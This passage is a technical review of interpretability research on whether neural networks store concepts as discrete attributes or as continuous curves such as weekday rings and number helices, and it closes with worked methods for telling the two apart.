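As with the parallelograms of word vectors, a good fit doesn't show that each part is simply present or absent.

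### Properties that move together

Psychologists in the 1950s asked people to rate words on scales such as soft–hard and kind–cruel, and found that dozens of scales largely reduce to three: good–bad, strong–weak and active–passive. Kozlowski, Dai and Boutyline (2025), in *Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings*, looked for the same structure in the input word vectors of language models. For each of 28 scales, they found a direction by averaging the vector differences within ten pairs of opposites. They compared the positions of 301 words along these directions with ratings from a survey of 1,750 Americans. The correlations for the Gemma 3 models ranged from 0.3 to 0.7, depending on the scale.

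Three components explained between 40 and 55 per cent of the variance in the words' positions on the 28 scales. If the scales had been independent and equally important, three components would have explained about 11 per cent. The first component was again good–bad. The second had more to do with vividness, as in *bland–savoury*, than with strength, and the third was roughly active–passive.

Kozlowski and colleagues then changed the vectors of single words. For instance, they moved the vector for "winter" towards *beautiful* by about a third of its length and asked the model whether it associated winter more with "kind" or "cruel". The model became more likely to answer "kind". Across all pairs of scales, these side effects grew in proportion to the cosine between the two directions. They reached about 10 percentage points for the most closely aligned pairs in the smallest model and were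 smaller in the larger models.

Such correlations are a problem for any account that treats each attribute as a separate item on a list. Suppose each item's vector is the sum of the directions $d_k$ of its attributes. The dot product of two items is then

$$v_i\cdot v_j = \sum_k\sum_l f_{ik}f_{jl}\,(d_k\cdot d_l)$$

The common-features model keeps only the terms where *k* and *l* are the same attribute. If *soft* and *kind* have directions of length 1 and a cosine of 0.3, a soft item and a kind item have a similarity of 0.3 without sharing any attribute. To predict similarities among items with 28 attributes, we would therefore need the 378 cosines between pairs of attributes in addition to the 28 weights.

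Correlation also reduces the number of different lists that can occur. 28 independent attributes allow about 268 million combinations. If the items lay in a three-dimensional space, 28 flat boundaries could divide it into at most 3,683 regions, and three graded dimensions would describe the items much more briefly. But roughly half of the variance lies outside the three components, so the real vectors allow more than 3,683 combinations.

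None of this rules out two-valued attributes, which can also be correlated. For example, *has feathers* is correlated with *has a beak*. The 28 scales measure impressions that people usually describe as matters of degree, and the study didn't test categories such as *bird*.

The side effects depend partly on how researchers make the change. If *kind* has the direction (1, 0) and *soft* has the direction (0.3, 0.95), a step of length 1 along *soft* also raises the value for *kind* by 0.3. A step of the same length along (0, 1) raises the value for *soft* by 0.95 and leaves *kind* unchanged. As long as the directions are linearly independent, researchers can change any one value without changing the others.

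Whitening also reduces side effects by removing correlations between directions. But Kozlowski and colleagues found that whitening lowered the correlation with people's ratings by about 20 per cent on average. They concluded that the overlap between *soft* and *kind* is part of what the words mean to people.

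## Which concepts do networks store as continuous curves?

*Soft* and *kind* overlap, but each has its own direction. The days of the week don't fit on one direction, because a straight line from Monday to Sunday would put those two neighbouring days at opposite ends. A circle puts every day next to the days before and after it. Since 2024, researchers have found circles, spirals and other curves in many networks. A feature manifold is a curve or surface of this kind, along which a quantity varies. These curves are the strongest evidence that networks store some concepts as positions in a continuous space.

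### Weekdays and months on a circle

A circular feature takes up two dimensions, but so do two unrelated features plotted together. To distinguish such cases, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, call a multidimensional pattern a single, irreducible feature if it can't be broken down in either of two ways. The first is a rotation that makes its coordinates statistically independent, as latitude and longitude might be for place names. The second is a division into parts that never occur together, like breeds of dog that each have a separate direction.

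A circle passes the test because one coordinate limits the other to two values, and because no straight line contains more than two of its points. But the test hardly distinguishes a full circle from seven separate points. Engels and colleagues measured the largest share of the data that fits into a narrow straight band. With the band width they used, that share is about 22 per cent for data spread evenly around a circle and 29 per cent for data split equally among the corners of a heptagon.

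Engels et al. (2024) used sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to search language models for features that lie on continuous curves. If activations lie on a circle, an SAE should learn many latents with directions spread around it, each similar to its neighbours. So they grouped latents with similar directions and rebuilt the activations from one group at a time. In GPT-2, three of about 1,000 groups showed the weekdays, the months and the years of the twentieth century, each in order around a ring. They also found rings for weekdays and months in Mistral 7B. They found few other shapes they could interpret, and don't know whether the method missed them or few exist.

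Researchers tested whether models use the rings by giving them prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral answered 31 of 49 weekday questions and 125 of 144 month questions correctly. GPT-2 got 8 and 10 right, about as many as it would by guessing, so a network can have a ring without being able to calculate with it.

Next, they located the ring in the activations for the weekday in the prompt, moved the activations to another day's position on the ring, and set the rest of each activation to its average. In the early layers of Mistral and Llama 3 8B, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the layer's whole activation vector. They also tried points inside and outside the ring in Mistral, and the answer depended mainly on the angle around the ring.

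### Counting the characters in a line

Emails and source code often break their lines at a fixed width. To predict a line break, a language model must keep track of how many characters are in the current line, although it receives text only as a series of numbered pieces. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (2026, first released in October 2025), Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues worked out how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku does this.

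When the model's activations in an early layer are averaged for each count from 1 to 150, the 150 averages form a twisting curve. Six directions contain 95 per cent of their variance. A linear probe predicted the count with an $R^2$ of 0.985, even though the averages do not lie along a straight line.

Ten latents from a relative of the SAE each respond to a certain range of the count. One is active between about 35 and 55 characters, and another between 45 and 65. For most counts, two are active at a time, and their relative strengths show where the count lies between them. Rebuilding the activations from these ten latents gave nearly the same curve, with slight kinks. Gurnee and colleagues regard the latents and the curve as two descriptions of one object.

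The curve also affects what the model writes. Removing its six dimensions made predictions much worse only where the next token was a line break. In one prompt, the line had 42 characters and the word "aluminum" no longer fit. Replacing the model's activations with the average activations for other character counts changed whether it predicted "aluminum" or a line break.

The model's attention heads, which bring in information from earlier text, compare the count with the width of earlier lines, which lies on its own curve. One head rotates the curves so that each count lines up with a slightly larger width. The cosine between matching points is at most about 0.25 before the rotation and close to 1 after it, so a large dot product means the line is nearly full. Several heads with different offsets together estimate how many characters are left. This wouldn't work if the counts lay on a straight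 line, because a linear operation could only stretch or shift them.

A straight line would also need either very large activations for high counts or very small steps between neighbouring counts. Giving every count a direction at right angles to the others would use 150 dimensions. A curve in six dimensions is a compromise between the two. On this curve, the cosine similarity between two counts' vectors falls below zero and then rises again as the counts get further apart.

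### Numbers on a helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied the numbers from 0 to 99 in three language models. They approximated the activation vector of a number *a* as

$$h_a = C\left[a,\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_1},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_1},\ \dots,\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_4},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_4}\right]^T$$

with the periods 2, 5, 10 and 100. The matrix *C* turns the nine values in brackets into an activation vector. The first value moves along a line, while each pair of cosine and sine goes round a circle. A line and one circle together make a helix, like a spiral staircase.

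On this account, the models add by turning dials. To add 37 and 25, a model turns the dial with ten positions 7 steps and then 5 more, which ends at 2, the last digit of 62. The dial with 100 positions ends at 62.

To test the formula, Kantamneni and Tegmark put activations for the correct number into a prompt with a different number and measured how much the score of the correct answer rose. They used either the real activation vector or one of three approximations: the helix, a polynomial in *a*, or a version that kept only the directions along which the activations vary most (the principal components). These are the results for the language model GPT-J.

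| Task | Real vector | Principal components | Helix | Polynomial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *a* + *b* | 8.34 | 6.13 | 7.21 | 3.09 |
| *a* − 23 | 7.45 | 6.16 | 7.05 | 2.93 |
| *a* divided by 5, rounded down | 5.48 | 5.24 | 4.55 | 4.55 |
| *a* times 1.5 | 7.86 | 6.65 | 5.16 | 4.84 |
| remainder of *a* divided by 2 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.11 | 0.88 |
| solve *x* − *a* = 0 | 6.70 | 4.77 | 4.56 | 2.98 |

The helix was the best approximation for addition and subtraction, but the principal components did better on three other tasks, so the network's representation of numbers probably has more structure than the formula describes. A helix fitted to the numbers in random order had no effect, which shows that the formula can't fit just any data.

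The helix is partly discrete, however. For whole numbers, the cosine with period 2 is 1 for even numbers and −1 for odd ones, and the sine is always 0, so this "circle" encodes only the attribute *even*. GPT-J's representations of numbers also jump between 99 and 100 along their main direction of variation.

### What distance along a curve means

*The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models* (Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley, 2025) proposes a theory that covers both discrete attributes and points in a continuous space. It defines a feature as a set of values with a distance between any two of them. An attribute that is simply present has one value, the values of a hierarchy of categories form a tree, and the values of a date form a circle.

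Their theory assumes that every value has its own direction, that the direction changes continuously with the value, and that the cosine between nearby values depends only on their distance *d*. If $g(d^2)$ is that cosine and $\phi(z)$ is the vector of length 1 for the value *z*, then

$$|\phi(z)-\phi(z')|^2 = 2 - 2g(d^2) \approx -2g'(0)\,d^2$$

for small *d*, because $g(0) = 1$. Each small step along the curve therefore has a length proportional to *d*, with the constant $\sqrt{-2g'(0)}$. Adding up the steps gives their theorem, in which distances along the curve are proportional to distances between values. The straight-line distance between two far-apart points can still be misleading, because the curve may bend.

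Modell and colleagues tested this on GPT-2's activations for the years of the twentieth century. The years were almost perfectly in order along the curve, but the distances didn't match the number of years between them, because recent years were too far apart. They then replaced each year with the logarithm of the number of years between it and 2019, when GPT-2 was released. On this scale, 1990 and 1999 are nearly five times as far apart as 1900 and 1909. The correlation with distance along the curve was then 0.99. They chose this scale after the simple one failed, so the result is weaker evidence than a prediction made in advance.

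An ordinary circle gave a correlation of 0.97 for the dates of the year in an OpenAI model that turns text into vectors. The evidence was weaker for colours. Modell and colleagues first had to reduce the OpenAI vectors to a few dimensions, and they found further structure in the dimensions they left out. Their method also requires guessing the right distance, which is harder for emotions than for dates.

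The theorem has no consequences for a concept with discrete values. A path needs a continuous range of values, so if there is no value between Monday and Tuesday, no path connects them.

Researchers have since found more such curves in language models. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026), Bhalla, Fel and colleagues filled templates with ages, temperatures, colours and days, and the activations of Llama 3.1 8B formed smooth curves and surfaces. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) compares distances in activation space with distances between a model's outputs. The models read random walks through a grid of arbitrary words. Distances measured along the surface in activation space reproduced the grid, while straight-line distances warped it. The grid had only separate points, so a surface can fit well even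 when nothing lies between the points.

### The patches of an image

DINOv2 is a vision model trained without labels. It divides an image into small patches and computes an activation vector for each. Fel, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained an SAE on these vectors in *Into the Rabbit Hull*. It had 32,000 latents, with eight active per patch, and explained more than 88 per cent of the variance.

Most latents were selective, but three were active nearly everywhere and encoded the patch's position in the image. Position takes up many dimensions in DINOv2's early layers and shrinks to a smooth two-dimensional sheet in the last layers. Within one image, the patch vectors also changed smoothly across objects, even after Fel and colleagues removed the position information.

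Networks may represent concepts as landmarks, such as *rabbit*, that an item can be more or less close to, rather than as directions that add up. An attention head outputs a weighted average of vectors, with weights that sum to 1, so its output always lies between those vectors. Several heads together produce a sum of such averages. For example, a patch of rabbit fur might combine one mixture of animals, one of colours and one of textures. If concepts are landmarks, that could explain why pushing activations further and further along one direction eventually stops working.

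Fel and colleagues present this as a working hypothesis, and the evidence for it is weak. About ten landmarks per image rebuilt the patches at least as well as the SAE did, but the SAE had to use one dictionary for all images. Paths from one patch vector to its near neighbours stayed closer to the data than straight lines did, but this is expected because such paths are made of steps between data points.

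They also prove that the final activations generally don't determine the landmarks. For example, a regular hexagon is the sum of three line segments, meaning that every point in it is a sum of one point from each segment. It is also the sum of two triangles. So one analyst could report three scales with two ends each, while another could report two concepts with three landmarks each for the same hexagon.

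### Twelve months without a circle

The rings may come from a symmetry in text. In *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) found that how often the names of two months occur together depends only on the number of months between them. They proved that word vectors learned from such counts must place months on a circle and years on a curve. The circle remained when they removed every sentence that mentions two months, because neighbouring months still occur with some of the same seasonal words.

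*Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (2026) extends the proof to other symmetries, including those of musical chords. The proof for months requires only twelve items and a symmetry between them. It requires no values between neighboring months, so a circle of months is not evidence of a continuous quantity.

Attributes can produce the same ring. Each run of six consecutive months, such as January to June or October to March, can be treated as an attribute, which gives twelve attributes. Two months that are *d* steps apart, going the shorter way round, share 6 − *d* of them.

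| Month | Steps from January | Attributes shared with January | Cosine with January on a circle |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | 0 | 6 | 1 |
| February, December | 1 | 5 | 0.87 |
| March, November | 2 | 4 | 0.50 |
| April, October | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| May, September | 4 | 2 | −0.50 |
| June, August | 5 | 1 | −0.87 |
| July | 6 | 0 | −1 |

Both measures put the months in the same order of similarity. The attributes also reproduce the distance along the ring, because two months always differ in 2*d* attributes. So even a perfect correlation in a test like that of Modell and colleagues would be as consistent with twelve attributes as with a circle.

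The attributes can also reproduce the circle. If each attribute has a direction in the plane that points to the middle of its run, the directions of January's six attributes add up to a vector that points exactly at January. The same works for every other month, with a vector of the same length. Both descriptions therefore fit the twelve activation vectors equally well.

The two descriptions grow differently as the year is divided more finely. Six of the twelve runs are enough to separate the months, because the other six are their opposites. Separating all 365 dates takes at least 183 runs, while a circle still needs only one angle, given more precisely.

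### Dictionaries that tile a curve

A sparse autoencoder trained on a ring can similarly use a few directions or many. Suppose an ideal encoder always rebuilds a point exactly from the two latents on either side of it. On a circle of radius 1 with four evenly spaced latents, the strengths of the two active latents add up to 1.27 on average. The sum falls to 1.05 with eight latents and 1.006 with 24. Four latents already give a perfect reconstruction, but adding more keeps reducing the sparsity penalty a little.

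Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025) confirmed in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* that SAEs divide a circle among dozens of latents in this way, which they call tiling. They were concerned that tiling could use up the dictionary. A second latent for the same attribute adds nothing, but each additional latent for a common curve may help a little, and these small gains can outweigh the larger gain from representing a rare attribute. In one simulation with a single such curve, an SAE with 100 million latents represented only 3 million features.

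It is unclear whether real SAEs waste latents like this. When the points in the experiments also varied in their distance from the centre, the SAEs stopped tiling early. Michaud and colleagues think this case may be more realistic, but they don't settle the question.

Bhalla and colleagues examined trained SAEs of five designs for Llama 3.1 8B. Ideally, a curve that spans three dimensions would always activate the same three latents. None of the SAEs came close. They spread each curve over many overlapping latents, most of which responded to only part of it, much as the Binary Autoencoder splits continuous quantities. On the curve for years, some latents responded to the last digit, and so activated every ten years, while others encoded the decade.

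Two SAEs trained from different starting points learn different latents, perhaps because latents can divide a circle equally well from any starting angle, so neither set need be wrong. A list of latents for *Monday*, *Tuesday* and so on is poor evidence that the network stores the days as separate attributes, because an SAE could produce the same list from a smooth ring.

### Fitting groups and curves

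One remedy is to group the latents that belong to the same curve afterwards. Bhalla and colleagues did this by fitting a statistical model of which latents tend to be active together and which exclude each other. The resulting groups matched the known curves for temperature and colour, and one group encoded the degree of uncertainty in scientific measurements. Grouping latents by the similarity of their directions, as Engels and colleagues had done, didn't separate the known curves in this test. Bhalla and colleagues consider their method a workaround, because many latents respond to parts of several curves.

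Other researchers build the groups into the autoencoder. In the block-sparse featurizers of *Structuring Sparsity* (2026), each activation vector is a sum of points from a few manifolds:

$$x = \sum_{i\in S} m_i$$

Here *S* is the small set of manifolds in use and $m_i$ is a point on the *i*th one. The autoencoder switches whole groups of directions on or off but lets the strengths of the directions within an active group vary freely. This combines both descriptions of a concept, since a temperature is either present in a text or not, and if it is, it has a graded value.

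*Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) uses a similar design with a penalty that lets each group shrink to the number of dimensions its feature needs. It also contains a proof that one group can hold an entire feature.

*Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds* (Dooms, Wiggins and colleagues, 2026) replaced the usual latents with quadratic ones, which multiply pairs of coordinates. A quadratic latent can describe a circle directly, because every point on the unit circle satisfies $x^2+y^2=1$. These latents reduced reconstruction error in language models. Autoencoders with different assumptions about shape found the same subspace, although their dictionaries differed.

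However, a group isn't automatically a concept. *Guided Group Featurizers (GGF)* (2026) shows examples of groups from several earlier designs that respond to unrelated parts of images, and uses marked objects to guide the training. *Beyond Linear Concepts* (2026) compares non-linear concepts between the layers of six language models, and found some near the top of one model that were active for almost any text. *MAxBench* (2026) therefore tests methods of this kind on six known concepts, including days and years, and on a random baseline.

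### Is there anything between Monday and Tuesday?

The main objection to all these curves is that researchers draw them through separate points. Engels and colleagues acknowledged this about the weekdays they studied, which formed seven clusters at the corners of a heptagon with nothing in between.

They therefore gave Mistral phrases such as "very early on Monday" and "very late on Monday". The early version lay closer to Sunday and the late one closer to Tuesday. A continuous ring would produce this result, but so would blending separate states for neighbouring days. The point halfway along the straight line from Monday to Tuesday is 90 per cent as far from the centre as the ring is, so a blend is hard to distinguish from a position on the ring in a plot.

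Bhalla and colleagues moved activations gradually from Wednesday to Thursday and saw the probabilities of the answers change smoothly. This is also weak evidence for a continuous curve, because a network's output changes smoothly along any path through its activation space, even a path between unrelated concepts such as *giraffe* and *Tuesday*.

*Spokes, not a Ring* (2026) tests the weekday ring more directly. It measures how much a tiny change in an early layer affects a much later one, at points around the ring and throughout its plane. If the days are separate states, small changes should have little effect near a day and a larger effect between one day and the next. The results favoured seven discrete states over a continuous ring.

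The answer may differ for other concepts. Character counts are whole numbers too, but the probes for them had a typical error of 5 characters, so the model doesn't seem to distinguish 41 from 42 as it does Monday from Tuesday. A list of 150 separate counts would therefore be more precise than the activations. But the overlapping ranges of the ten latents can divide the counts into as many as 21 stretches of about 7 characters each, so knowing only which latents are on might give the count almost as precisely as the curve does.

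## How can one tell which description fits a given network?

Both descriptions can fit the same character counts almost equally well, so researchers need better tests than goodness of fit. Several exist, but each can also mislead.

### Models of equal length

We can compare the two descriptions fairly by fitting a two-valued model and a graded model to the same activations and allowing both the same number of bits. If the activation vectors have 4,096 coordinates and we store each coordinate of a direction with 16 bits, one direction takes 65,536 bits. Each item then takes one bit per two-valued attribute, or four bits per graded dimension with 16 possible values. The table gives the number of bits needed for 10,000 items whose sizes are spread evenly over a range.

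| Model | Bits for directions | Bits for items | Variance in size explained (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attribute | 65,536 | 10,000 | 75 |
| One graded dimension | 65,536 | 40,000 | 99.6 |
| Four attributes | 262,144 | 40,000 | 99.6 |

Four attributes can match the graded dimension if their directions are parallel and have lengths in the ratio 8:4:2:1, like the place values in a four-digit binary number. But they take almost three times as many bits in total. For a property with only two values, the graded dimension wastes three bits per item.

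We should also test how well both models predict items that were not used to fit them. With activations, we can estimate a new item's values from half of the neurons, then use those values to predict the activations of the other half. A similarity matrix needs stricter rules, because its entries partly determine one another. If both models predict equally well, as they do for the ring of months, testing items with intermediate values may distinguish them.

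The two-valued model must also be allowed to include attributes such as *has fur*. If the direction for *has fur* overlaps with the direction for *animal*, a dog gets a higher value for *animal* than a frog does. Without the extra attribute, a graded model can then fit better even though both are equally animals.

Nobody seems to have published a comparison that meets all these conditions. The nearest is *Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States* (Cacioli, 2026), a study of numbers in six language models. Cacioli averaged the activations for each number from 4 to 20 over four sentences and compared the distances between the averages with two predictions. The first was the difference between the numbers' logarithms. The second added 1 to this difference if one number had a single digit and the other had two.

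The second prediction correlated better with the distances in every tested layer of all six models. The best correlations were 0.94 and 0.92 for the chat version of Llama 3 8B, and 0.70 and 0.60 for Phi-3.5-mini. The boundary at 100 mattered more, with 0.68 against 0.44 for Llama. For temperatures, adding a boundary between cold and hot made the prediction worse.

Numbers in these models thus seem to have both a graded size and an attribute, *has two digits*, much as Navarro and Lee described digits by a line plus attributes. Cacioli held out no items but fixed the added 1 in advance, so tuning it doesn't explain the better fit. The check at 15, where an added boundary did not help, is weaker evidence than it looks. The logarithms of 11 and 19, the most distant numbers in that check, differ by only 0.55. Adding 1 is a large change compared with such differences, and could spoil the prediction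 even if there were a small boundary at 15. The contrast between 100 and 150 is more convincing, because the added 1 was large relative to the differences in both cases. It raised the correlation by 0.16 to 0.48 on average at 100 and by at most 0.04 at 150.

### Two peaks or one

If a network represents *animal* as an attribute, the items' values along its direction should form two groups, but noise spreads each group out and may merge them. Schilling, Watkins and Watkins show in *Is Human Height Bimodal?* that when two equally large groups follow bell curves with the same standard deviation σ, the combined curve has two peaks if and only if the groups' averages are more than 2σ apart. The average heights of women and men are too close together to produce two peaks, although statistics teachers like to use them as an example.

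To see where the limit comes from, let the averages be *m* and −*m*. The combined curve is symmetric, so it has either a peak or a dip at zero. Its second derivative there is

$$f''(0) = \frac{1}{\sigma^3}\left(\frac{m^2}{\sigma^2}-1\right)\varphi\left(\frac{m}{\sigma}\right)$$

where φ is the standard bell curve, which is always positive. A dip needs a positive second derivative, so *m* must be larger than σ.

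| Distance between averages | Peaks | Height of the dip, compared with the peaks (%) | Items on the wrong side of the midpoint (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1σ | 1 | – | 31 |
| 2σ | 1 | – | 16 |
| 2.5σ | 2 | 87 | 11 |
| 3σ | 2 | 64 | 7 |
| 4σ | 2 | 27 | 2 |

When the means of the two groups are 2σ apart, a threshold at the midpoint classifies 84 per cent of the items correctly, yet a plot of the values shows a single hump. At 2.5σ there is a shallow dip between two humps, but a plot with a few dozen items would probably not reveal it.

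Rare attributes are harder to detect because the second peak vanishes if one group is small enough, even when the averages are far apart (*Maximum Number of Modes of Gaussian Mixtures*, 2017). If the averages are 3σ apart, at least 19 per cent of the items must have the attribute for a second peak to appear, but at 4σ a little over 1 per cent is enough.

*The topography of multivariate normal mixtures* extends the 2σ rule to many dimensions, where an attribute can be visible in a combination of neurons but not in any single one. Suppose the average values for items with and without the attribute are 1σ apart in each of nine neurons with independent noise. No single neuron shows two peaks. When the nine values are added, the averages are nine times as far apart but the spread is only three times as large, so the averages are three standard deviations apart and two peaks appear. Researchers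 should therefore plot the values along a fitted direction, again using only held-out items.

Averaging over sentences also helps to tell a discrete attribute from a continuous one. If two groups are 1.5 standard deviations apart in single sentences, averaging each item over nine sentences reduces independent noise to a third, so the groups are then 4.5 times the new standard deviation apart. A continuous quantity such as size doesn't split into two groups, however many sentences we average. But averaging can't remove differences between items that persist across sentences, such as those between the dog and the frog.

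The opposite error is to create two groups through the choice of items. Suppose the sizes of objects follow a bell curve and a researcher keeps only the smallest quarter and the largest quarter, say ants and thimbles in one group and elephants and lorries in the other. This leaves a gap 1.35 standard deviations wide between the groups, and their averages are 2.5 standard deviations apart. Opposites are useful for finding a direction, but to plot the distribution along it, we need items chosen without regard to size.

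### Stable regions and activation plateaus

Another kind of test is to change an activation gradually and observe the output. Heimersheim and Mendel did this with GPT-2 in an interim research report from July 2024. Pushing a real activation in a random direction changed the output less than giving a random activation the same push. Real activations thus seem to lie on activation plateaus, which are regions where moving the activation changes the output relatively little.

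In *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) took two prompts that differed only in the last word and mixed their activations after the first layer, moving from one to the other through 50 mixtures. For "The house at the end of the street was very" and "The house at the end of the street was in", the output of Qwen2-0.5B hardly changed at first, then jumped, then hardly changed again. For prompts ending in "a cloud of mist" and "a cloud of dust", the output changed almost in proportion to the mixture.

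Across 1,000 pairs of unrelated prompts, the jumps were sharper in larger models and after longer training, and untrained models showed almost none. Janiak and colleagues concluded that activation space contains stable regions that match differences in meaning. They saw similar results in several other model families but not in Gemma. However, *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* (Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim, 2026) reported plateaus in Gemma 2 9B.

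Such a jump looks like an attribute switching on, but later layers can produce it from a representation with no steps at all. Suppose a value *x* between 0 and 1 passes through layers that each compute

$$g(x) = \frac{x^2}{x^2+(1-x)^2}$$

This is a gentle S-shaped curve that moves values away from the middle.

| Starting value | After 1 layer | After 2 layers | After 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0.31 | 0.16 | 0.00 |
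| 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.31 | 0.04 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.69 | 0.96 |
| 0.60 | 0.69 | 0.84 | 1.00 |

The starting values are evenly spaced, but after four layers nearly all of them are close to 0 or 1.

A 2025 follow-up, *activation plateaus where and how they emerge*, reports a similar pattern in GPT-2 Large. Each later layer made the plateaus flatter and the jump sharper, and the number of layers between the change and the measurement mattered most. Holding the outputs of the MLP blocks, which transform each position's vector separately, at their average over the whole path made the plateaus disappear. Holding the attention blocks constant had little effect. A step in the output is therefore evidence about what the network does with a value, and researchers have to measure in a given layer to learn about the representation there.

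A smooth change doesn't prove that there is a continuum either. In *Language Models Are Implicitly Continuous*, Marro, Evangelista and colleagues (2025) gave Llama 3 mixtures of its input vectors for "apples" and "bananas". As the mixture shifted from apples to bananas, the model's answer to whether they were red changed smoothly from "yes" to "no", but its answer for their most common colour went from red to green to yellow. Marro and colleagues take this to mean that the model represents a fruit between apples and bananas that is neither red nor yellow.

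A simpler explanation is that apples and bananas can both be green. Suppose the probabilities of red, green and yellow are 0.60, 0.35 and 0.05 for apples, and 0.05, 0.30 and 0.65 for bananas. If the model averages its scores for the two fruits, which are logarithms of probabilities, the three colours get relative weights of 0.17, 0.32 and 0.18. Green is then the most likely colour even if the model represents no fruit between apple and banana. Janiak and colleagues would also predict the smoothness for two words this similar.

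Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim used plateaus for a different question, namely whether some directions are special. They turned activations in an early layer towards *wealth*, towards *gender* or towards mixtures of the two, and recorded how far they could go before a late layer changed by a fixed amount. They described the results with

$$\left(\frac{x}{x_0}\right)^p + \left(\frac{y}{y_0}\right)^p = 1$$

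where *x* and *y* are the two parts of the push at the edge of the plateau, and $x_0$ and $y_0$ are the pushes needed along each direction alone. If *p* is 2, an equal mixture needs as long a push as a pure direction, so neither direction is special. If *p* is larger, the mixture needs a longer push, by a factor of $2^{1/2-1/p}$.

In Gemma 2 9B, the median *p* was 2.30 for directions that separate known concepts, 2.19 for SAE latents and 2.02 for random directions. Five other models gave similar results for the known concepts. A *p* of 2.30 means that the mixture needs a push only about 5 per cent longer, so the preference is real but slight, like the one de Varda and colleagues found for the models' own axes. The preference could be larger for the network's true features if the tested directions only approximate them. In a toy network with known features, *p* was between 3 and 3.4, which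 means a push 12 to 15 per cent longer. Even a larger preference would only be evidence about which directions matter, not about whether features take only two values along them. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim also mention that preliminary searches found directions with a high *p* that did not behave like features.

### Steering at several strengths

Steering a model at several strengths gives a dose-response curve. The usual summary of this curve doesn't show whether the effect is gradual or sudden. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026), for example, measures steerability as the slope of the straight line that best fits the effect at different strengths. With strengths of −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2, a gradual effect of 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1 has a slope of 0.25, while a sudden effect of 0, 0, 0.5, 1 and 1 has a slope of 0.3. Because the slopes are nearly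 the same, researchers need to publish the whole curve.

The steering strengths on the curve should also be scaled to the distances between real activations. At layer 6 of GPT-2 Small, two real activations are about 82 units apart on average, according to *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* (2024), so a push of 5 units is small and one of 200 goes far beyond what the model normally computes. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) cites several studies in which strong steering made models perform worse. An effect that levels off at high strengths may therefore be due to damage rather than to an attribute that is fully on. Each item should also be tested at every strength. *Continuous Interpretive Steering for Scalar Diversity* (2026) used five strengths but gave different ones to different items. That suited its purpose, but here it would confuse the effect of strength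 with differences between items.

Cacioli's experiment included a dose-response test on the chat version of Llama 3 8B. The test shifted activations at four strengths along the direction that separates one-digit from two-digit numbers, and measured the change in the model's confidence about which of two numbers was larger.

| Layer | Change in confidence at full strength | Average change with random directions |
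|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.621 | 0.009 |
| 8 | 0.242 | 0.006 |
| 16 | 0.018 | 0.002 |
| 23 | 0.058 | 0.002 |
| 27 | 0.010 | 0.001 |

The effect grew steadily with strength in every layer but the last, though four strengths are too few to distinguish a steady rise from a blurred step. The push raised confidence in layer 5 and lowered it in layer 8, so the same boundary can have opposite effects in different layers.

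Cacioli concludes that the middle layers, where the boundary is clearest, contribute little to the network's output. The length of the pushes may partly explain this result. At full strength, the push in each layer was as long as the weight vector of the probe that defined its direction. Such a vector tends to be shorter where activations are larger, and activations usually grow from layer to layer, so the later layers may have received much weaker pushes relative to the distances between their activations.

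The evidence conflicts on whether the distribution of values predicts the result of steering. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) links clear separation between positive and negative examples to successful steering, while *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) found no relationship across 50 behaviours. The second study measured the distance between the averages of the two groups. As with the peaks, that distance may mean little unless we divide it by the spread within each group.

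### Repeating the analysis

A list of attributes is more trustworthy if it stays the same when the random seed, layer or item set changes. Rerunning the analysis on one network from a new seed tests the method, while retraining the network from another starting point tests whether the data and task lead to the same attributes. Separately trained networks have different axes, so one has to compare which items have each attribute rather than the attributes' directions.

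Two runs will agree to some extent by chance. Suppose each run produces 100 attributes, each held by a random half of the items. For an attribute from the first run, the best match in the second will agree with it on about 54 per cent of the items if there are 1,000, but about 78 per cent if there are only 20. Two runs can also disagree simply because the table of attributes isn't rigid.

Even perfect agreement doesn't show that the values are discrete, because a sparsity penalty can produce the same zeros every time. Changing the items is more informative. On a continuum, the boundary between "small" and "large" depends on the items, and is perhaps 30 centimetres for pets and 5 metres for vehicles. The boundary for a discrete attribute such as *animal* should stay in the same place whether the animals in the sample are pets or whales.

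An attribute need not appear in every layer. In Cacioli's models, the boundary at 10 was clear in the middle layers but absent from the early and late ones. If two peaks appear only late in a network, the later layers may turn a quantity that the earlier ones represent by degree into a discrete attribute.

### Animacy and size, step by step

The order of the tests matters because a badly chosen set of items spoils every later test. A researcher studying animacy and size could proceed as follows.

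1. Draw several hundred objects at random from a large list, and add some borderline cases for animacy, such as corals and robots. Make sure that living and non-living things cover the same range of sizes, since otherwise the two directions will overlap. Set half of the objects aside.
2. Record each object's activations in many sentences. Use the first half of the objects to find a direction for animacy and another for size, and do the same for a random division of the objects as a control.
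3. Plot the values of the objects set aside, first for single sentences and then for averages over more and more of them. If animacy is an attribute, its two groups should separate as the noise shrinks. The values for size should remain spread out.
4. Fit two-valued and graded models with the same total number of bits, and predict hidden neurons for the objects set aside. For animacy, extra levels should bring little improvement. For size, they should keep helping until noise hides the finer differences.
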